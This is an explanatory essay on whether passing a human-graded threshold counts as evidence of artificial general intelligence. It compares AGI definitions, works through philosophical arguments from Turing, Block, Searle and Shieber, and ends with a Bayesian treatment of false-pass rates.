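# Whether passing a peer-graded threshold is sufficient evidence of artificial general intelligence

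## What a peer-graded threshold is and what AGI is taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Computer scientists adopted the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some of them felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Earlier descriptions of a generally intelligent machine had included physical skills. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says physical skills dropped out of the definition once it became obvious that machines would keep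 struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Companies now claim that AGI is here or close. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its model Astra, as Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He adds that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others. Some proposals for settling such claims would have qualified people mark an AI's work, and would recognise AGI when the marks are high enough. Whether a high mark would be sufficient evidence depends on how the marking works, what "sufficient" means, and what AGI is.

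### Tasks, graders and a cut-off

A peer-graded threshold is the minimum score that work must receive from people competent to do it or to judge it. Applying the threshold requires a sample of tasks and a group of graders, who may be interrogators in a conversation, examiners, journal referees, working professionals or members of an expert panel.

In an invented example, an organiser collects 200 legal briefs written by an AI system and pairs each with a practising lawyer's brief on the same matter. Three other lawyers, all generalists, read every pair without knowing which brief the AI wrote. The system passes if they judge its brief as good or better in at least half of the comparisons. The outcome depends on every part of this arrangement, so the same system might fail if the organiser added oral argument to the test, replaced the graders with specialists in the relevant law, or raised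 the cut-off to 90%.

Many well-known AI tests don't need graders. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, a coding test runs the submitted program against prepared cases, and the rules of chess determine who has won. These tests still involve human judgement, but people decide what counts as correct before the system responds, and nobody needs to understand the response afterwards. Graders decide after reading the response, so they can mark work for which nobody could write a key in advance, such as an essay or a proof that uses an unexpected method. However, the score then depends on what the graders notice, and two competent groups may mark the same work differently.

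Graders also usually see a finished product or one conversation and know little about the training that produced it. This is decisive for at least one definition of AGI, though it hardly matters for some others.

### Sufficient by definition and sufficient as evidence

Some claims about AGI tests treat passing as AGI by definition, while others treat it as evidence of AGI. Similarly, passing a driving test makes someone a qualified driver by definition, but it is only evidence that she will drive safely in snow.

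A pass is *sufficient by definition* if being AGI just means passing. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined human intelligence this way in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. A pass is *sufficient as evidence* if AGI is something other than passing, and the pass makes it very probable that the system is AGI. A false pass, in which a system clears the threshold without the general ability the threshold is meant to detect, is possible only in this second sense.

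*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, makes a useful comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence, in essence, as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have some deeper structure. If someone redefined "random" as "passes these particular tests", anyone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed each test, and it would count as random. The paper concludes that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests for it have limits.

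Their argument is a reason not to define a property by a test, but it doesn't show that tests are useless. A sequence that passes many varied tests is much more likely to be random than one nobody has tested. The two readings differ in which later discoveries matter. If a system passes and then turns out to be unable to learn a new card game, someone who defines AGI as passing can accept this without changing the verdict, and critics can only reply that the definition is a poor one. Someone who treats the pass as evidence has to ask how often systems with that sort of gap would pass, which requires a definition of AGI that does not mention the test.

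### Definitions that compare a system with people

The best-known definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles he published in 2026 as less about the future and more about the present.

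*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the Charter definition compares AI with human workers in an occupation but does not specify which occupations count, or at what quality, level of supervision or cost. It is also unclear whether a system must replace workers or only be able to. The case for the definition is that AGI matters largely because of its effect on work. Whether AGI had arrived also mattered commercially, since rights in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on it for a time. The case against the definition is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system may displace a worker because it is cheap and runs at scale, and it may equal people in areas that have no labour market.

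Professionals could in principle judge whether a system outperforms them, but they would need to grade work from most of the economy. Because the definition requires the system to be "highly autonomous", they would also need to know how much help it had, which they can't tell from finished documents alone.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. One dimension is performance, or depth, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people. The other is generality, or breadth. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality: "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". An Emerging system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*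 (2025) describes the higher levels using percentiles of skilled adults: a Competent general system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system exceeds everyone. A system can rank high on performance but low on generality, as does AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which counts as Virtuoso but narrow. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. Competent AGI matches most earlier uses of "AGI", and they placed the language models of the time one level lower, at Emerging.

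A percentile compares a system with people. To place a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults at translation, somebody has to mark translations by a representative group of skilled adults, on the same tasks and to the same standard. The proposal does not supply this comparison. Scientific American points out that it does not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish human baselines. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

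Some researchers accept the two dimensions but conclude that AGI is already here, because only breadth belongs in the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues to Musser that the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, because one could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had already announced its arrival in 2023, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If he is right, a demanding cut-off on quality tests for the wrong thing, and a low mark across a very wide range of tasks would be better evidence of AGI than a brilliant mark in one profession.

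The psychometric definition goes the other way and insists on human proficiency in every area. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility and proficiency", that is, in the breadth of its abilities and in how good it is at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The list has ten entries:

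- general knowledge, such as science and history
- reading and writing
- mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus
- on-the-spot reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information while someone is using it
- long-term memory storage, or learning new things and keeping them
- long-term memory retrieval, or recalling what is already stored
- visual processing
- auditory processing
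- speed at simple tasks

Each ability contributes at most 10 percentage points to an "AGI Score", and 100% signifies AGI. A system that knows far more mathematics than any well-educated adult still gets only 10 points for it, and the surplus cannot make up for a zero in memory storage. AGI therefore requires the whole profile of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, a score of 57%. They leave out motor skills and touch, and say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could meet their definition without meeting the Charter's, or the reverse.

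Unusually, this definition provides for human marking. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a collection of well-scoped tasks, not an automatic evaluation, and write that anyone can assess by hand whether a system solves them. The doubt is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists validated these tests on people. Aguilera Briones observes that this validation shows that the procedures are repeatable, but not that an adapted item measures the same property in a machine as in a person.

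### Skill acquisition and universal intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" across some range of tasks, rather than its performance on them. The definition accounts for priors (what the system had built in at the start), experience (how much practice or data it has had) and generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before). If two systems with similar built-in knowledge get the same amount of practice on tasks not announced in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

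Chollet treats skill as only the output of intelligence. He argues that developers can give a system skill without making it more intelligent, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying more and more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. Given unlimited data for a video game, such a table could play the game well with almost no capacity to generalise. OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, illustrates the worry. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

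In people, skill at chess goes with planning, memory and the ability to learn from study. Many researchers in the 1970s supposed that a machine would need all of these to win, but Deep Blue won without them. A grader who infers general ability from excellent work is relying on a connection that holds among people, and Chollet argues that nobody may assume it holds for a machine whose training they do not know. He also remarks that people have been poor at recognising intelligence in unfamiliar beings. They concede it reluctantly, and mainly when the behaviour looks human, as language and tool use do. Under his definition, human graders can judge the level of skill a system has reached, but somebody must also establish what the system started with and how much experience it used. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he treats general intelligence as a spectrum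 rather than a property that a system has or lacks.

Some of today's sceptics make a similar complaint. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. It would have read far less than people and learn and reason better.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any system at all, from a fly to a prediction algorithm, without taking human beings as the yardstick. They collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns the sentence into a number:

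$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule for what the agent observes next and what reward it receives. A game, a puzzle or an exam can be an environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
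- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the result.

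An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Success in simple environments therefore counts most, and an agent gets a high score only by doing well in a great many of them. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in chess, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. A crude learner that just remembers which actions earned rewards scores higher, because nearly every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

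The weights implement Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and this is the most disputed step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for this particular weighting. Chollet objects to the goal of a universal measure. He argues that a measure of intelligence has to be tied to some scope of tasks, and that the only scope we can meaningfully assess is the tasks that matter to people.

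No set of marks could establish $\Upsilon$, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute $K$. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that one can approach the value but never finish calculating it. The formula also ranks agents without marking the point at which one becomes generally intelligent, and Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They suspect that people, whose brains are specialised for the human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

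### The view that AGI has no yes-or-no definition

This may suggest that the term AGI has no fixed meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and for the same reason plan poorly for the long term. She regards AGI as little more than a good marketing slogan.

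*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) similarly argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The term "human-level" does not specify them, since people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. The paper then proves that a system can meet such a definition for one mixture of tasks and stop meeting it after an arbitrarily small change in the mixture, if the change brings in tasks on which the system's performance collapses.

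Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. This rules out a method that is right about every possible system, but people can still gather good evidence about a particular one. His argument about mixtures of tasks bears more directly on grading. A peer-graded threshold supplies most of what he asks for, since the sample fixes the tasks, the marks measure performance, and the organisers can state the budget. A pass then means that the system performs this well on tasks like these, with these resources. He says nobody can go from there to the unqualified claim that the system is AGI.

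### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones examines what happens when people judge the same facts by different definitions of AGI. He sorts current definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then tests them on the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He composed this claim from common arguments of 2023–2025.

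If AGI means performing tasks better than people do, the claim can succeed, provided the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough. Under the economic definition, the question stays open without evidence that systems are replacing labour on a large scale. On the scale in "Levels of AGI", the systems rate as "Emerging". They don't meet the psychometric definition, because they had severe deficits in long-term memory, or Chollet's, because they did poorly on unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. Some people don't answer because they reject the yes-or-no question.

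The phrase "well-educated adult" occurs in both the claim and the psychometric definition, but it leads to opposite verdicts. The system passes if it has to beat that adult at a selection of tasks, but fails if it has to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. Somebody who cites high marks from professionals and then speaks of "human-level" intelligence may move from the weaker requirement to the stronger without noticing.

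Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a defender of the claim could reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, demanding human-like memory or skill at contrived puzzles looks like changing the standard after it has been met. He does not try to refute this. He says it is an argument about which definition of AGI should have authority, and that its proponents should make it openly.

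The comparison is limited because it comes from a preprint whose sole author chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring himself, and no independent raters have repeated the exercise. The version of the performance definition he scored is his own reconstruction, which nobody had proposed. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for newer systems. The divergence is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the wording of the definitions and a reader can check it without trusting his scores.

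The table assumes the best possible case for grading: competent and honest graders, and as many tasks as they could want.

| Definition | What it counts | Could human marks satisfy it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Paid work | Yes, if graders cover most kinds of work and can see how much help the system needed |
| "Levels of AGI" | Depth and breadth of performance | Yes, if graders also mark a representative group of skilled adults on the same wide range of tasks |
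| A well-educated adult's range of abilities | A complete profile across ten areas | Yes, with a clock for the speed tasks, and only if the system succeeds in all ten areas |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Skill gained relative to priors, experience and difficulty | Not alone: marks record skill, and somebody must measure the rest |
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | No: marks could at most help to estimate it, and it has no cut-off |
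| No usable yes-or-no definition | Nothing that would settle the question | No: marks describe performance on stated tasks, and there is no AGI line for them to reach |

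## Whether the right performance could ever be enough

Under three of the definitions in the table, grades from humans could establish AGI if the graders were good enough and the tasks broad enough. Many philosophers deny that grades could establish any kind of intelligence, because they think intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and graders see only the answers. The dispute predates the term AGI and began with a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing.

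### Turing's substitution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, and thought it absurd to settle it by surveying how people use the word "think". He replaced it with a question based on a party game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later writers usually have the interrogator tell a machine from a person, and call this the Turing test.

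Turing didn't treat passing as necessary for thought. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it failed, but said this need not trouble anyone if a machine passed. Some people objected that a machine could produce the right words without thinking. He replied that nobody observes another person's thinking either, and that we usually follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

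Turing expected the questioning to be searching. In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan, so the examiner asks about "a winter's day". Turing noted that examiners use such oral questions to find out whether somebody understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

Turing's question was about thinking, and he set no standard for generality. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes this point in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He observes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. Turing had a precise idea of universality in computing, in which one machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the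 same idea to intelligence.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block first makes Turing's test as strong as he can. Because human judges may be gullible, he replaces them with a requirement that the machine have the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that would have this capacity but no intelligence.

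Suppose the test lasts an hour. A keyboard has only so many keys and a person can type only so fast, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. Block imagines programmers who write out every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a remark, A.
2. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with A, and types the reply, B, that comes next in it.
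3. The judge types another remark, C.
4. The machine searches for a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and again types what comes next.
5. The two continue like this until the hour is over.

The machine passes because intelligent people chose each reply in advance to suit the whole conversation up to that point. If the judge refers to a joke from forty minutes earlier, the reply fits because the person who wrote it could see the joke. Passing a longer test would only require a longer list of prepared replies.

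Block says this machine has the intelligence of a toaster. It only searches and copies, so the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. That processing need not resemble a human's, and Block allows that Martians with quite different inner workings could be intelligent. He also doesn't think that every machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence, because a program that reasoned or learned would arrive at replies its programmers had never considered.

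If Block is right, passing the test does not by definition make a system intelligent, because a system could pass without intelligence. A pass could still be excellent evidence of intelligence, since his example shows only that such a system is imaginable and leaves open how often one would occur in practice.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is often discussed alongside Block's machine, but it has a different target. Searle imagines himself locked in a room while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses an English rule book to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding.

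Block objects to one kind of processing, so a program that reasoned its way to its answers might satisfy him, but not Searle, who could carry out its steps by hand to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

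Searle's argument is about understanding, whereas most of the AGI definitions above are about what a system can do. Someone could accept his argument and still call the room AGI under OpenAI's Charter definition, if it worked autonomously and outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

### Shieber's reply

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that nobody could build it because its list grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

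By a rough calculation, a list with a reply to everything an interrogator could plausibly say in a few sentences would use up the information capacity of the observable universe. A classic estimate is that each character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, because the earlier characters make most of the next one predictable. An interrogator who types 400 characters, or about 70 words, therefore has roughly $2^{400} \approx 10^{120}$ plausible things to say. By generous estimates, the whole observable universe could hold about $10^{120}$ bits.

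Developers might still build a smaller list and hope that the interrogator stays within it. Shieber answers this with the interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a questioner poses unpredictable challenges and each correct response makes it less likely that the responder is bluffing. If a list covers half of what an interrogator might say at each turn, the chance that it covers everything said over twenty turns is about one in a million. A list that fitted into a real computer would cover far less than half. A pass therefore can't logically rule out a look-up table, but it makes one too improbable to matter in practice.

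A system that passes under unpredictable questioning must have some compact procedure for producing suitable replies to remarks nobody prepared it for, and Shieber thinks this compactness supplies what Block found missing. But if the developers know the questions beforehand, a small list of answers is enough to pass. Passing is also weak evidence of generality, because an hour of typed conversation can't show whether the system could learn a trade over several months, and many possible procedures lie between a giant table and whatever goes on in people.

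Discussing the look-up table on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin calls the point about size "true but beside the point". He argues that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, its size is an open question. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, settle that question because they are unintelligent, their output is generally good, and they are much smaller than the universe. This argument can't persuade anyone who thinks LLMs are intelligent, since it assumes they aren't. But Maudlin is right that Shieber rules out only the table, and that another unintelligent procedure might be compact enough to exist.

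### Skill that developers can buy

A developer can get a good score by storing enough examples that any new question resembles an old one, without storing every conversation. Chollet's objection is that a score measures skill, which developers can raise with built-in knowledge or training data. The objection therefore applies to systems far smaller than Block's machine. Two students with the same exam mark may differ greatly in how fast they learn if one spent a year on past papers and the other spent a weekend on them.

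Chollet also distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. A system may handle inputs it has never met because its developers foresaw them and prepared it. Its success shows its own ability to generalise only if the developers didn't foresee the situation either. Interrogators struggle to present an LLM with such situations because its training covers a large share of all public text. A question they invent on the spot may be new only in its wording, because thousands of people have already asked and answered something similar.

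*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts this argument with "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Bubeck and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Whether those tasks were novel in Chollet's sense depends on what was in GPT-4's training data.

Failures are ambiguous for the same reason. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that a low score may mean that a system lacks the ability, or only that it never encountered the material. Readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) debated a case of this kind. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. They learn from written opinions, which often omit the political or economic considerations that moved the judges. Another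 participant replied that this looks like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that no test of what a system can currently do can avoid this problem. That seems too strong, because testers can look for tasks that developers are unlikely to have anticipated. Chollet tried to do this with his puzzles, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite scores in the low single digits on the second set, ARC-AGI-2, as a sign that memorisation had been hiding weaknesses. Newer systems have weakened that evidence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions.

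### The case that accumulated performance is enough

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a Comment (an invited opinion piece) arguing that AGI has already arrived. Four academics at the University of California San Diego wrote it: the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen.

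Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require both breadth and depth, as "Levels of AGI" does. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Since no person knows everything or masters every field, they don't require a machine to do so, and they don't require it to think as humans do.

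Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, sets out the evidence as a "cascade" of increasingly demanding tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one experiment of 2025, interrogators took the LLM GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
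- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, since few people ever reach it.

The step from this record to intelligence follows Turing's reply about other minds. We judge whether a person understands by her conversation and the problems she solves, not by looking inside her head. No single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates". Chen and colleagues add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for LLMs. Anyone who accepts the inference for people but rejects it for machines therefore has to explain the difference, and some philosophers think nobody can. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote on Leiter Reports that the conclusion had been true for more than two years, and Martin Peterson wrote on Daily Nous that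 he found Chen and colleagues' piece convincing.

Chen and colleagues also answered several objections in advance. They say that general intelligence doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They say it doesn't require goals of one's own either, because an oracle that spoke only when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner complains on Daily Nous that they assert this about the oracle without arguing for it. General intelligence may well require the ability to form new goals in new situations, as many researchers think.

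Children pick up concepts from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. This answers the objection if AGI is a level of performance. But if it is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet argues, the faster learner is more intelligent, and the chess example supports his view.

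### Judging machines as we judge people

Maudlin offers the explanation that Chen and colleagues ask for. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that a human brain produced it without outside help, and he regards this knowledge as part of the evidence, not as a prejudice. A glance is normally enough to tell whether an item in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to manufacture things that look like fruit. He would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers to give these answers.

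The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises the same worry about design in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers optimise an LLM to produce plausible language, so he calls it circular to treat plausible language as a sign of thought. His objection is strong for conversation, where sounding right is most of the task, but weaker for mathematics, because a proof that only sounds right usually has a gap that a competent referee can find.

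In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people for another reason. He argues that we have no complete account of how the human mind produces behaviour, and that our concept of intelligence comes from humans. But we do know how LLMs work, he says, which is by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Since that mechanism already explains their behaviour, he sees no need to attribute intelligence to them as well. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

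No machine could meet this standard, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. A complete neuroscience would explain human behaviour just as fully, and few people would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. We also probably don't know the relevant mechanism. "Predicts the next piece of text" describes an LLM's task but explains little about how the LLM performs it, and Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

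Researchers could try to find out by examining a system's internals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from scoring answers, from mechanistic evidence, which concerns a system's internal representations and mechanisms. Mechanistic evidence supports the strongest claims about cognition, but it is scarce, partly because outsiders seldom have access to the internals of the largest models. Nearly all the evidence for most abilities attributed to LLMs is behavioural.

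The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks that no such research is needed. He first argues that defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also finds the definition too broad, since a good enough imitation would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a prospector who defined gold as a yellow metal. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and skill at mathematics or language is its usual result. He regards the cascade as another version of the Turing test, concerned with what would lead us to call a machine intelligent rather than what would make it intelligent.

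He then compares AI with stage magic. We know that the magicians Penn and Teller aren't performing real magic, however good the trick, because we know what kind of methods they use. In the same way, he says, engineers design computers to simulate intelligence using methods that require no intelligence. Following Searle, he argues that programs respond to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning.

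The comparison assumes what Feser needs to show. Everybody agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but the two sides disagree about whether computation can amount to reasoning. If Feser is right that it can't, no grade could count against him, but then it's unclear what his view predicts. One reader of his blog asked whether there is any task he thinks computers will never do. If there isn't, Feser could agree with a defender of the economic definition about the result of every possible test and disagree only about what to call it.

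Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more empirical version of the objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, and that the difference matters because it shows up later, in unfamiliar conditions. In the 1960s psychologists taught pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

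Their more recent example is an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed on the final rating. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. To catch this difference, a grader needed only to look at the stated confidence as well as the ratings. The experiment is therefore at least as good an argument for grading more than the final answer as for giving up on behavioural tests.

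### Whether more tests make up for weak ones

Subasioglu and Subasioglu object to the cascade itself, arguing that a series of tests can establish general intelligence only if each tier measures what people think it measures. They say this is doubtful for many AI benchmarks, and that the tiers don't all measure the same property.

Several imperfect tests can together make a strong case if they have different flaws, but the case is weaker if they share the same ones. A conversation, an olympiad paper and a PhD-level question look very different, yet a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing has an advantage on all three. None of them tests whether the system can remember next month what it learned today.

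Examiners don't check an olympiad medallist's other abilities, because in people such abilities usually go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to break this pattern, with superhuman capacities in some domains and subhuman ones in others. The comparison with people is weakest here, even for a reader who cares only about what a system can do. Chen and colleagues can reply that people have gaps too, and that nobody demands universal mastery of them. But we know roughly where people's gaps are. For an AI system, a mark on one task is a much less reliable guide to performance on the tasks that the graders left out.

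## How much a passing mark should change our belief

A passing mark on an unreliable test can still be evidence of AGI, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change our belief. The calculation needs three probabilities: the probability we assign, before grading, to the system being AGI (the prior), the probability that an AGI would pass, and the probability that any other system would pass. Nobody knows these numbers for a real test of AGI, but we can use invented ones to see which matters most.

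### Why the false-pass rate decides the matter

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are AGI, so that a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being AGI. An AGI passes the test 95% of the time, which allows for the occasional careless grader, so 95 of the 100 pass. What a pass means then depends on the other 900 systems:

- If half of them pass, there are 450 false passes alongside the 95 AGIs. A system that passed has a 95 in 545 chance of being AGI, or about 17%.
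- If 5% of them pass, there are 45 false passes, and the chance is 95 in 140, or about 68%.
- If 1% of them pass, there are 9 false passes, and the chance is 95 in 104, or about 91%.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities:

$$P(\text{AGI}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{AGI})\,P(\text{AGI})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{AGI})\,P(\text{AGI}) + P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not AGI})\,P(\text{not AGI})}$$

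The likelihood ratio is the chance that an AGI passes divided by the chance that a system that isn't an AGI passes. It is 1.9, 19 and 95 in the three cases. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a likelihood ratio of 19 turns them into 19 to 9, which is 68% again.

The table repeats the invented example for people who start with different priors.

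| Share of non-AGI systems that pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 66% |
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |

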